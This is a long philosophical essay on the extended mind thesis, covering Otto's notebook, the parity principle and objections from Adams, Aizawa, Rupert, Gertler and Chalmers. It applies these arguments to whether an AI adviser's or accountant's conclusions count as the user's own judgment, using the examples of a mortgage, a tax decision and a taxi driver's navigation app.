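# Extended-mind arguments about AI advisers and their users' own judgment

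## The extended mind thesis and the case of Otto's notebook

The extended mind thesis is the view in the philosophy of mind that parts of a person's thinking can lie outside her body, so that a notebook or a computer may belong to her mind as literally as a region of her brain does. The thesis took its present form when Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a forgetful man's notebook could contain some of his beliefs. Extended cognition is the general view that outside resources can be literal parts of thinking. Defenders of its main rival, embedded cognition, agree that people rely heavily on tools and surroundings when they think, but treat these as supports for a process that stays inside the person.

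Most of the examples in this literature are simple objects such as pencils, slide rules, Scrabble tiles and diaries. People ask AI systems for conclusions as well as facts, for instance whether to accept a job offer or which of two treatments to prefer. If a user consults an AI adviser all day and accepts its answers as readily as her own recollections, the adviser might well meet the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for the notebook. If it did, and so became part of her mind, there would still be a question of whether its verdicts were hers.

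Suppose a woman has to choose between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage and consults an adviser. She is the principal, the person who receives the advice and on whose behalf someone makes the decision. Judgment is forming a view about what is true or what to do, such as her conclusion that one loan suits her better. Copying the two interest rates onto a sheet of paper is not judgment, since it only stores information for later. If the adviser recommends the fixed rate and explains why, and she weighs the explanation against her plan to sell the house in three years before choosing, she has made an advised judgment. If she signs whatever form the adviser sends, the adviser has in effect decided for her, and this is a replaced judgment. The bank cannot tell the difference, because the paperwork looks the same and the loan may be the same too.

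The usual way to distinguish the two cases, by who did the judging, assumes a boundary between the principal and her adviser that defenders of extended cognition question. If the adviser is part of her thinking, its reaching a view might be one way she reaches a view, and then nobody has replaced her. In a footnote to the preprint of their paper, Clark and Chalmers quote a 1992 science-fiction novel by McHugh whose narrator has just acquired a permanent link to a computer system. He wonders what time it is, and "10:52" pops up. Until then he could separate his own thoughts from the system's output, but now he asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

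### From a rotation button to the parity principle

The 1998 argument starts with three ways of doing the same task. A person looks at geometric shapes on a screen and judges whether they would fit into certain sockets. In the first case, she rotates each shape in her imagination. In the second, she can do that or press a button to rotate the image on the screen more quickly. In the third, set in the future, she can use either her unaided imagination or a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer did.

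Clark and Chalmers argue that mental rotation is plainly cognition and that rotation by the implant seems to be on a par with it. The button does the same computational work as the implant, except that the work is spread across a person and a machine. Anyone who counts the implant's rotations as cognition but not the button's must therefore explain the difference, and the only evident difference is that the button's circuitry lies outside the skull. Citing the skull would beg the question, because the parties disagree about whether the skull marks the edge of thinking. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark adds a Martian born with the fast-rotation machinery. He thinks nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental, which makes it harder to deny that the implant's rotations are mental too.

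Players of the computer game Tetris steer falling shapes into gaps, and they can rotate a shape either in their heads or by pressing a button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a piece fits, and not only to position it once they know. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make a problem easier to think about. Someone who pours cement into a hole in a dam, by contrast, does it because they want the hole filled.

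Clark and Chalmers draw from these cases what philosophers now call the parity principle. If a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it also counts as cognitive outside it. Clark describes the principle as a rule of thumb, and in his later wording the outside part belongs to the cognitive process "for that time", meaning while the person is using it. The principle guards against prejudice about location, but it does not specify which processes count as cognitive. Readers must already know that to apply it, and much of the later criticism starts from this requirement.

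In the original paper, Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking may have to be portable, since a person can take her brain anywhere but may leave a calculator at home. They partly accept this and conclude that an outside resource must be *reliably* coupled to the person, meaning that it is generally there when she needs it. They point out that the brain isn't perfectly reliable either, since people temporarily lose capacities when they sleep or drink. Reliability in this sense doesn't require accuracy, so a calculator with a faulty square-root key would be reliable if its owner always had it in her pocket.

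### Otto, Inga and the step to beliefs

So far the claim concerns processes. Someone could accept that pressing a button is part of the process of solving a puzzle and still insist that mental states, such as beliefs and desires, depend on the brain alone. Clark and Chalmers noticed this and offered a second, more ambitious argument that beliefs can also depend partly on things outside the brain.

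Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Everyone would agree that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, or standing, meaning that it stays in memory and guides action when the occasion arises. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries and looks it up when he needs it. He also hears about the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook entry plays the same part in Otto's life as the stored memory plays in Inga's, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

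Clark says the most common response is still that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed the belief about the museum when he read it. He calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that the same steps could be described for Inga: she believed that her memory held the address, consulted her memory, and then came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street. Nobody describes Inga this way, because when she sets off she simply uses her memory and has no beliefs about the memory itself. Otto, after years of practice, uses his notebook with as little thought. Mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what he does would add a term that explains nothing.

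Twin Otto is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. If notebook entries can be beliefs, then Otto and Twin Otto believe different things although their brains are the same. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already reached a similar conclusion, arguing that what a person means by "water" depends in part on the world she has lived in, even if nothing inside her would reveal it. But two people who differ only in the way Putnam describes behave identically, whereas Otto and Twin Otto go to different streets. Clark and Chalmers call their view *active* externalism because the outside element affects what a person does at the moment of action.

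Twin Otto's case also confirms that a notebook entry need not be accurate to count as a belief. His notebook is wrong, but Clark and Chalmers still credit him with the mistaken belief, just as they would if he had misremembered.

Clark and Chalmers judge the remaining differences between Otto and Inga shallow. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, but Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep and cannot consult them. Someone might take the notebook away, but a surgeon might also interfere with Inga's brain. Otto's link to his information is slower and narrower than Inga's, but they imagine that her friend Lucy has an unusual biology that gives her a similarly poor connection to her own memory, and Lucy still believes what she remembers. They argue that people *ought* to use the word "belief" in a way that includes Otto, whether or not English speakers already do, because the wider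 notion would be more useful in explaining what people do. Finding the verdict on Otto odd therefore does not refute it, but readers need not accept the change of usage until they see its benefit.

### The conditions that an outside resource must meet

Clark and Chalmers saw that their argument might count too many things as part of the mind, so they listed four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. Other philosophers now call these the trust-and-glue conditions. Clark's later list keeps three of them.

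| Condition | The 1998 list | The later list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant | The resource is reliably available and its user typically turns to it |
| Easy access | The information is directly available to him without difficulty | The user can get at the information easily whenever she needs it |
| Automatic endorsement | Otto accepts the information as soon as he retrieves it | The user accepts it more or less automatically and does not usually scrutinise it; she trusts it about as much as a clear memory |
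| Past endorsement | Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason | Absent |

Clark and Chalmers themselves call the fourth condition, past endorsement, "arguable", because people may acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting them. In a footnote they consider removing history from the account altogether, so that only a person's present relation to the resource would count. This matters little for notebooks, which usually meet the condition anyway, but it matters for an adviser because the user has not accepted its verdict before she hears it. A strict reading of the condition would therefore exclude nearly everything an adviser is for. The case for counting an adviser as part of someone's mind depends on dropping the condition, or at least weakening it considerably.

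The conditions can be met to varying degrees. Clark and Chalmers say that the notion of belief applies less clearly the further a case is from Otto's, and that some cases may have no definite answer. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except perhaps for someone unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark later applied his three conditions to a few examples. An implant and Otto's notebook meet them, but a book in his home library does not. Mobile access to Google also fails, because people do not automatically endorse what they find with it. Other people usually fail too, though Clark allows rare exceptions. These verdicts depend on people's habits, which change. Chalmers has reported a joke by his colleague Ned Block that the thesis was false when he and Clark wrote the paper in 1995 but has since become true with the spread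 of smartphones.

On automatic endorsement, Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks and other tools sit in a public space where other people can deceive their users, and that humans have therefore learned to check what they perceive far more carefully than what they remember. Clark replied that people differ in how much they check, and that the amount of checking is a good test of whether a source is part of a person's mind. The less guarded a person is towards a source, the more its signals work like signals inside the head. On this view, if Otto noticed something wrong and grew cautious, the notebook would then stop being part of his mind.

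Clark's answer is reasonable for a store of addresses but has an awkward result when applied to the mortgage. By his test, the woman who questions her adviser's recommendation keeps the adviser outside her mind, while the woman who signs without reading comes closest to bringing it inside. The second woman's failure to scrutinise the advice made it look as if the adviser's judgment had replaced her own, yet on the extended view the same failure helps make the adviser's verdict hers.

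### Coupling and the mark of the cognitive

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have been the thesis's most persistent critics. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accepted that thinking could in principle extend beyond the body but denied that anyone had made the case that it now does. Their later reply to Clark, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, begins with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake behind the joke the coupling-constitution fallacy. Defenders of the thesis, they say, conclude that an object is part of a person's cognitive apparatus from the fact that she interacts closely and dependably with it. But close interaction does not make one thing part of another. The neurons that lead to a muscle interact closely with it, since they make it contract, but are not part of it.

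In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers answers that the objection mistakes the thesis for the argument. He says nobody infers that the notebook is part of Otto's mind merely because Otto is coupled to it; the inference relies on the parity principle. Clark similarly answers that a notebook by itself thinks no more than a single neuron does. He claims only that the notebook, once integrated into the rest of Otto's mental life, does a job that anyone would call cognitive if an inner system did it.

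The reply answers the pencil objection, but it relies more heavily on the parity principle, which works only for someone who can already tell cognitive processes from others. Adams and Aizawa also make this point, saying that one needs a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no settled one. They propose that cognitive processes must involve content that is not derived. The ink marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers have conventions about them, whereas a thought has its meaning without any convention. Cognitive processes must also, on their view, be of the right causal kind. Human memory shows regular patterns, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best, and no such regularities are likely to cover everyone who uses a notebook, a photo album or a string round the finger.

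Clark disputes both parts. He says that a person who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles, one for each of two sets, is surely thinking, although convention determines what the overlap stands for. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but that a mental image of the circles could get its meaning in some quite different way. Neither side has much support here, because no accepted theory explains how mental images get their meanings. On causal kinds, Clark argues that the processes inside the head may themselves be a mixed collection, united by the part they play in guiding behaviour. An entry in Otto's notebook need not behave like a human memory while it is stored there, provided that it guides his behaviour as a belief would when he consults it. Chalmers says more bluntly that requiring it to behave like human memory would be a kind of chauvinism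 about cognition.

Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. To show that devices process information differently from brains, Adams and Aizawa listed devices such as DVD players, phones and digital cameras, and observed that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars while these devices cannot. Machines now do all three, though not necessarily in the way brains do, which is what the objection concerns. Still, an argument from what devices cannot do is weaker against an AI adviser than it was against a camera. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, described much of the dispute as misunderstanding that hides a couple of real disagreements, and others have since tried to advance the debate. Kirchhoff (2014), in *Extended cognition and constitution*, for example, rests the case for extension on the way people physically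 handle outside resources under shared norms, such as the rules for working a sum on paper, and argues that this version escapes the fallacy.

### The embedded alternative and the spreading mind

Robert Rupert's criticism is in some ways more damaging to an account of advice, because he accepts nearly all of the claims about how much thinking depends on the environment. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert 2004) presents the embedded view as a serious rival to the extended one. On the embedded view, cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in ways researchers had not expected, on outside props and the structure of the environment. Rupert gives the example of a man alone in a room with his best friend. To turn and speak to her, he does not need to search a detailed inner picture of the room for her face. Because she is the only other living thing there, he can look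 for whatever moves. The room makes his task easier, and one can explain how without calling it part of his mind.

Rupert argues that scientists should prefer the embedded account if it explains the facts as well as the extended account does, because it disturbs established theory less. He also warns against inferring that one thing is part of another because it is relevant to it. A historian cannot fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

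Clark and Chalmers's answer is that treating the notebook as a separate object adds needless steps to the explanation of Otto's behaviour. Rupert replies that a good science of memory needs the distinction between inner and outer stores. His main example, directed at Mark Rowlands, another defender of extension, is conversation. To follow a long conversation, a person has to keep a running model of what both parties have said. Someone who kept that model on paper would ruin the exchange by stopping to write and leaf through pages between remarks. Inner and outer stores therefore behave differently, and a psychologist who grouped them together could not explain why one speaker succeeds and the other fails. The example is persuasive about working memory, the small, quick store that people use from moment to moment. It is weaker against Otto, whose notebook stands in for long-term memory, where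 a few seconds' delay does little harm.

Rupert's other well-known case concerns cognitive bloat, the worry that the mind would spread too far. Otto calls directory assistance whenever he needs a number, can easily reach the operator at any time, and accepts whatever number he hears. The first three conditions then imply that Otto already has a true belief about the telephone number of everyone in the directory. Rupert finds this absurd, and most readers will agree.

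The past-endorsement condition would prevent it, since Otto never consciously accepted those numbers. But Rupert thinks that defenders of extension cannot comfortably rely on this condition. People acquire some ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them, so it would be arbitrary to demand conscious acceptance only of beliefs outside the head. Conscious acceptance also takes place inside the organism. If an entry becomes a belief only once the inner person has approved it, then the inner person has a special authority, and it seems more natural to say that she uses the notebook than that it is part of her. Rupert allows that a defender could accept this authority without contradiction, because the thesis requires only that some parts of the mind lie outside the organism. But he doubts there would then be any reason to prefer extension to embedding.

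Chalmers replies to the worry about bloat that requiring endorsement on retrieval removes some of the excess beliefs, and requiring past endorsement may remove more. He would happily accept the rest as a surprising but correct consequence. That might be tolerable for telephone numbers, but a trusted adviser on all subjects would make the excess far larger, because its user would acquire standing opinions on everything it could be asked about.

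Some researchers consider the debate between embedded and extended cognition out of date. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, treat the two views as rival sets of hints about where scientists should look. They think the real work is building models of particular mechanisms, whose components may be inside or outside the body. That may be good advice for laboratory research, but a complete model of how the woman and her adviser produced a signature on the mortgage would still not settle whether the decision was hers.

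### Chalmers' doubts

The 1998 paper lists its authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", according to a note on its first page, and Chalmers is second. He says he remains very sympathetic to the thesis but has some doubts about its truth, and he has formulated what he considers by far the strongest objection to it.

Clark imagined a woman, Diva, who can no longer do simple division after slight brain damage. Engineers restore the ability by connecting an external silicon circuit to her brain. Clark thought that anyone who accepted the circuit as part of Diva's thinking had accepted his main point. Katalin Farkas objected that this makes the point too weak, and Chalmers agrees, because Adams, Aizawa and Rupert all readily accept cases like Diva's but reject Otto's notebook. Chalmers suggests the difference is that Diva's circuit connects directly with the rest of her brain,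 whereas Otto has to look at his notebook and write in it. He therefore restates the thesis to be about outside things that a person interacts with through her senses and movements.

A principled objection to the thesis, put this way, is that the mind may simply be whatever lies between perception and action. Otto's notebook would then fall outside his mind because he has to see it, whether or not skin and skull mark the mind's boundary. In the original paper, Clark and Chalmers tried to deny that Otto perceives the notebook in the usual sense, and likened his reading to the flow of information within a brain. Chalmers now calls that "something of a stretch" and accepts that Otto sees the notebook. He thinks the best response is to reject the proposed boundary and accept some revision of ordinary ideas, because beliefs outside it can explain behaviour in much the same way as beliefs inside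 it. He does not regard the objection as decisive, but he does not claim to have removed it.

His argument about consciousness is more conservative. He suggests that conscious experience requires information that is directly available for controlling thought and action. Information that has to come in through the eyes is available only indirectly, so consciousness does not extend into notebooks even if belief does. If that is right, a principal's conscious weighing of advice stays in her head however closely she works with the adviser. The objection from perception also applies fully to an assistant whose answers she reads or hears, but would apply much less to a device connected directly to her brain.

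### A store and an adviser

An older objection, by Keith Butler, bears most directly on judgment. Butler argued in 1998 that control stays inside the head because the brain, not the notebook, has the final say, whatever outside things contribute. Clark replies by applying the same test within the brain. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, nobody would conclude that a person's mind consists of her frontal lobes, because her long-term memories belong to her mind even though they decide nothing. Otto's notebook can likewise be part of his mind without having the final say.

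This argument defends the notebook well by comparing it with long-term memory, which also stores information and leaves decisions to something else. The comparison does not help defend a resource that makes the decisions itself.

Otto learned that the museum was on 53rd Street, accepted it, and wrote it in his notebook. Because he already held the belief when he wrote it down, it seems natural to call it his even while the notebook is in his pocket. The user of an AI adviser has never held the adviser's verdict, and in most cases it did not exist until she asked. So we cannot say that she believed it before she looked, as Clark and Chalmers say of Otto. The button that rotates pieces in Tetris is a closer model, since it carries out a process rather than just storing a result. But the player still sees for herself whether the piece fits, while the user asks the adviser to make the corresponding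 judgment for her.

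## Human advisers as part of a client's mind

People relied on human advisers to reach conclusions for them long before artificial advisers existed, and Clark and Chalmers briefly consider such human advisers near the end of their paper. They see no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not consist partly of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. The main requirement is "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility", and a relationship that lacks these overall might still have them in one domain. The waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and her secretary, accountant or collaborator might hold other beliefs of hers.

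A footnote that appears only in the online version of the paper describes a real couple, the basketball coach John Wooden and his wife Nell. They attended 36 consecutive Final Fours, the closing rounds of the American college championship. Wooden rarely remembered names, so Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies.

Nell Wooden mostly supplied names that her husband had presumably once heard, and the waiter reminds the customer of preferences formed by eating. People hire accountants largely for what accountants work out. Clark and Chalmers do not distinguish between reminding clients of what they already knew or liked and working out something new for them, and in this passage they do not mention past endorsement, the disputed fourth condition. Clark was more guarded later, and gave other people's opinions as his example of what a person normally scrutinises.

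If an accountant can hold a client's belief, one belief can belong to two people. In *The Narrow Mind*, Brie Gertler imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and neither can tell who wrote what. On the extended view, a single entry is then a belief of both men, so their minds overlap. Gertler finds this troubling because people seem to have special access to their own beliefs, whereas Otto and Ingo both learn what Otto believes by reading. Clark answers a similar worry by saying that exclusive access is just a fact about how human memory happens to work. If scientists found a way for one person to tap into another's memories, the memories would still belong to the person who had them first. That seems right for stored information, but it is less helpful when the shared item is a conclusion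 that only one of the two people reached.

### An accountant who remembers and an accountant who decides

Suppose Ruth owns a bakery and buys a new oven. She can deduct the whole cost from this year's taxable profit or spread the deduction over five years. In the storing case, she compares the options in January, expects higher profits later, and decides to spread the cost. She tells her accountant, who makes a note. By December she has forgotten her decision, so she phones him, he reads it back, and she acts on it at once. In the deciding case, Ruth never thinks about the question. The accountant compares the options, decides to spread the cost, and sends her a completed return with the same figures as in the storing case, which she signs without reading.

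| Condition | The accountant stores Ruth's decision | The accountant decides for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met: she rarely acts on a tax matter without asking him what she settled | Met: she never acts on a tax matter without him |
| Easy access | Met, at least in office hours: he answers when she phones | Met: the completed return arrives before she asks |
| Automatic endorsement | Met: she accepts what he reads out as she would a clear memory | Met in her conduct: she signs without checking, but does not know what she is accepting |
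| Past endorsement | Met: she made the choice consciously, and the note exists because she did | Not met: she never considered the question, and the figure is there because he chose it |

Ruth's case, the deciding one, fails both parts of the past endorsement criterion. She had never consciously accepted the conclusion, and her acceptance is not why it is in the return.

The case for automatic endorsement is also weaker than it looks. Otto reads "53rd Street" and believes it, but Ruth reads nothing, so she trusts the accountant without endorsing any claim about ovens. Terry Dartnall raised a related worry with Clark, that a chip in someone's head containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not give him knowledge of nuclear physics. Clark replied that people can learn a Latin text by rote without understanding it, and that this still counts as knowledge of some kind. But someone who recites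 a Latin argument without understanding it has formed no view about whether its conclusion is true, and Ruth has not even learned any words to recite.

A defender of extension might say that Ruth endorsed the conclusion in advance when she told the accountant to handle her taxes as he saw fit. Gertler describes an extreme case of such advance permission. Elsa wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and mistakes an evil demon for a virtuous creature, so she willingly gives him control of her thoughts. He then causes whatever beliefs he likes in her. Gertler thinks that this blanket permission satisfies the fourth condition, and that Clark and Chalmers must therefore accept the demon as part of Elsa's mind. But she seems to read the condition too loosely, because it requires the person to have endorsed the *information*, and Elsa endorsed only its source.

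Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* contains a milder case that points the same way. Clark had once suggested that an outside resource must be tailored to its user. Rupert asks whether it would be enough for Otto, as king, to order his subjects to compile a telephone directory for his personal use, and hopes nobody would say so. He also considers William Lycan's proposal that the person must have caused the outside record to exist. But one keystroke can create an enormous database, so Rupert thinks the person would at least have to grasp what the record means. Ruth caused her tax return to exist much as the king caused his directory to exist.

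Ruth can still take advice, because the requirement of past endorsement excludes the accountant's conclusion only until she accepts it. If she reads his reasons, thinks them over and agrees, she has made a judgment with his advice. If he then files the note and reads it back to her next year, he is storing her decision.

The other option is to drop the condition, as Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest. Ruth would then believe, while the return was still on the accountant's desk, that she should spread the cost of the oven. If she had also authorised him to file returns without her signature, that belief would cause the filing without her ever consciously thinking about it. Gertler raises this kind of problem with a robot that Otto programs with the contents of his notebook. She argues that if his stored beliefs can produce behaviour directly, the robot's movements would seem to be Otto's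 own behaviour. To exclude them, a defender of the extended mind would have to insist that behaviour involve Otto's body, which fits badly with the claim that skin and skull have no special importance.

### The patient who always defers to her doctor

Clark and Chalmers come closest to the deciding case in another footnote to the online version, about a patient who always defers to her doctor. The footnote refers to a thought experiment in Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental*. A man with arthritis comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His belief is false, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines a community in which people also use the word "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. In that community, the same man, with the same bodily history, would mean something else by the same words and have a different belief.

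Clark and Chalmers ask whether extending the mind might produce beliefs like the one in Burge's arthritis example, since a patient might defer to her doctor in everything she does about her disease. "Perhaps so," they answer, but they point out differences. Her extended belief would depend on her current working relationship with the doctor, not on the history of a language community. Its content would also differ. Burge's patient falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, while the deferring patient would have "something like a true belief" that she has some other disease there. If she consulted medical experts only about the meanings of words, the result might be the same as Burge's.

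Because the doctor made this diagnosis, crediting the patient with it goes well beyond crediting John Wooden with names, as Clark and Chalmers tentatively do. She may still sincerely say that she has arthritis in her thigh. On their account, she would have a true belief that contradicts what she says, and the mistake that gave her a reason to see a doctor would no longer be a simple mistake.

The best argument for crediting her with the diagnosis is that it explains why she takes the tablets for the other disease, which nobody would predict from her own opinion. But one person's beliefs can explain another's behaviour without belonging to both. A pilot's beliefs about the weather explain where the passengers land, and nobody attributes those beliefs to the passengers.

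### Turning the parity principle round

The parity principle, applied in the usual direction, does not help much with Ruth. If she compared the two deductions in her head, everyone would call that thinking, but the accountant's comparison is already thinking, and it is his. Clark and Chalmers devised the principle for notebooks and buttons, which do not think by themselves, so they did not need to ask whose thinking it was.

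Suppose a conclusion about the oven arises in Ruth's brain through a process that she does not direct and cannot question. If that conclusion would not count as her judgment, then her accountant's conclusion does not count as her judgment just because it plays the same part in her life.

Hunches give only partial reason to think it would count. Ruth may sense that a batch of dough will fail before she can say what is wrong with it. She did not direct the process behind the hunch and cannot inspect it, yet most people would call the hunch her judgment, and perhaps good judgment. If lack of direction disqualified it, very little would count as judgment, since people do not direct the processes by which they recognise faces or notice that a sentence is ungrammatical. But a hunch fits only half of the description. Although Ruth cannot examine how she arrived at it, she can question the result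 by testing a piece of the dough or deciding that she is just tired. The hunch also comes from her own years of baking and will change as she learns more.

Inserted thoughts fit the whole description. Clark observes that people who suspect aliens of putting thoughts into their heads begin to treat what comes from inside with the caution that people usually reserve for perception. His test is how far a person guards against a source, so thoughts that someone really had inserted would pass as long as the victim suspected nothing. Elsa is such a victim if she never becomes suspicious, and she cannot avoid the beliefs that the demon gives her. Gertler objects that if Elsa read Descartes, who imagined a demon of this kind, and wondered whether one controlled her, she would be wondering about something outside herself. A theory that makes the demon part of her mind is inconsistent with this.

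Gertler accepts, though, that the resulting beliefs are Elsa's. She holds them and acts on them, but the demon formed them. If judgment means forming a view, then a belief can be someone's own without being her judgment. Ruth is better placed than Elsa in that she could telephone the accountant and challenge him, but worse placed in that she does not hold the belief he formed.

People act on most of their hunches without examining them, so Ruth's failure to challenge the accountant matters less than how a conclusion responds to her reasons. If she decides to close the bakery in two years, her sense of what to spend and save will begin to shift, while the accountant's five-year schedule will stay the same until someone tells him. But some of her hunches come from prejudices that she absorbed as a child and would reject if she recognised them, and it is reasonable to say that these are not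 her own judgment either.

We cannot use parity to decide which cases to start from. Someone confident that hunches are part of the mind may conclude that the accountant is part of Ruth's, while someone confident that he is not may come to doubt that hunches are. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* argues more generally that there is also an internalist parity principle, and that choosing between the two requires first deciding whether the mind extends.

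Gertler avoids the choice by accepting that Otto's notebook and his stored memories have the same status and placing both outside the mind. In *Overextending the mind?* (2007) she concludes that the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences, those active at the time. Clark and Chalmers had already rejected such a view because it reduces a person to a bundle of passing states with nothing to connect them. Gertler replies that a lasting organism could connect a person's passing states without being part of her mind, just as cars from one factory form a real group because of their common origin, although the factory is not a car. Her view keeps both versions of the accountant out of Ruth's mind, but it does not by itself determine who judged. Elsa's demon-given beliefs are active, so on this view they are part of her mind, even though the demon did the judging.

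### Who has the final say

Control might seem a better guide to whose judgment it is. In *Internal Affairs*, Butler (1998) suggested that final control by the brain may be a mark of a truly cognitive system, and added that inner processes contribute to a task quite differently from outer ones.

Clark replies that the frontal lobes might have the final say without being the whole mind. He adds, following Daniel Dennett, that perhaps no part of the brain has the final say, and asks whether the mind would then have disappeared. He suspects that much of the opposition to the extended mind rests on a mistaken picture of the thinking person as an inner chooser, separate from her memories and habits.

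Clark's reply works when the accountant only stores Ruth's choice. The accountant's note about the oven records what she chose in January, as her own memory would, and consulting either one in December doesn't involve a new decision.

In the deciding case, Butler's test gives two results, depending on what counts as control. Ruth could refuse to sign, so formally the final say remains in her head and the decision is hers. But she would have signed whatever figures the accountant sent, so in practice the control is in his head. The test distinguishes a person's head from an object, and is little help when control could be in either of two people's heads.

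For the deciding case, Dennett's possibility is more promising to a defender of extension than the comparison with memory. If control within one brain is spread over many parts, it might also be spread over two people. But the result would be a larger thinker made up of Ruth and her accountant. Rupert discusses a similar claim by Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a team navigates a large ship and argued that the group as a whole can remember, perceive and hold hypotheses. Rupert does not dismiss the idea, though he thinks many people are rightly confused when asked whether groups have minds. If Ruth and the accountant formed such a group, the decision about the oven would belong to the pair, and Ruth would have contributed only her signature.

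The accountant also has aims of his own. He may prefer to spread the cost because a large deduction invites questions he would have to answer, while Ruth would take the risk. Her memory can mislead her, but not because it has aims of its own. Sterelny's objection that people have reason to be wary of what reaches them through a public space therefore applies more strongly to the accountant than to the notebook. Sterelny describes the parts inside an organism as co-operative and adapted to one another, whereas the senses also bring in signals from other agents who may profit from deceiving it.

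Clark replies that inner channels are vulnerable too, since an alien might be able to interfere with someone's synapses. He thinks the normal level of vulnerability is what matters, and that people's checking habits are a good guide to it. Otto's habits probably are a good guide, since few people have reason to forge entries in his notebook. The normal level is higher with an adviser who has a stake in the outcome, and Ruth's failure to check is poor evidence that it is low. She may not check because her adviser has proved honest for twenty years, or because December is her busiest month.

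Treating the accountant as part of Ruth would also have odd moral results. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases be as serious as interfering with her person. This is plausible for stealing Otto's notebook, but it would be strange to say the same of a rival firm that offers the accountant a better job, or of the accountant when he accepts it.

A perfectly loyal accountant would have no conflict of interest, but his conclusion would still be his own judgment. Ruth can make it her own belief by understanding and accepting it, as people ordinarily do when they learn from one another, without making him part of her mind. Whether the same is true of an AI adviser depends partly on whether it has anything like the accountant's mind and aims. That question is harder to set aside for an assistant that acts unprompted than for one that only answers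 when asked.

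## A driver who relies on an opaque navigation app

A navigation app compares routes and selects one, much as Ruth's accountant compared two deductions, but few people would say the app has thoughts or aims of its own. This avoids one difficulty with counting the accountant's comparison as part of Ruth's thinking, which is that it was already part of his. If the app's comparison is part of anyone's thinking, it is most plausibly part of the driver's.

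In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025), Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always drives with an AI navigation app on and does not question its instructions while everything seems to go well. She knows the city through the app and makes little use of street signs. She has become very good at getting around with it, and perhaps safer too, since it can show her speed limits and roads to avoid, but she could hardly find her way without it.

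They offer her as an example of someone with an AI extender, an AI system that is a non-autonomous part of a person's cognitive process. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who proposed the term, contrast extenders with autonomous systems such as delivery robots. They also distinguish an extended person from a group that includes a person and another agent. Ruth and her accountant could at most have formed a group, but the driver and her app might be a single agent, with the app as an unusual part.

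The driver meets the three conditions that Clark kept in his later list. She uses the app on every journey, and can get an instruction from it at any moment by listening or glancing at the screen. She also automatically endorses its instructions, turning left when she hears that she should. Her trust lasts only while things seem to go well, but this doesn't count against her, because people trust their memories in the same way. Someone who remembers a bakery on a corner and finds a bank there will begin to doubt her memory. The driver's endorsement is more complete than Ruth's, since Ruth never read her tax return and the driver hears every instruction and acts on it.

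She does not meet the disputed fourth condition, past endorsement, because the route did not exist until she entered the address.

Suppose a driver can take a passenger to the railway station through the centre or round the ring road. Her app stores a map of both routes, but choosing between them takes judgment. If the app shows the ring road and she weighs this against the roadworks she passed that morning, she makes an advised judgment. If she would have followed any route it showed, the app has in effect chosen, and this looks like a replaced judgment, although the passenger assumes that she picked the route. A defender of the extended-mind view could reply that the app's comparison of the routes was part of how she picked one.

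### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter attends to the job and not to her hammer while she works. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point about a blind person with a cane, who feels the pavement at its tip and not the vibrations in her hand. A beginner would notice the hammer or the cane itself. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, say a tool has transparency-in-use when its user stops noticing it, and they describe this as seeing through the technology.

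Calls for transparency in AI are usually about being able to see into a system and find out how it works or what effects it has. Andrada and colleagues call this reflective transparency. Opacity, the user's inability to see how a system reaches its outputs, is the lack of one part of it. People can understand a device without being able to use it smoothly. A mechanic, for example, may know exactly why a broken engine won't start. The taxi driver, by contrast, can read the display at a glance and operate the app without effort, all without knowing how it ranks routes. With some machine-learning systems, even the designers cannot say precisely how a given output came about.

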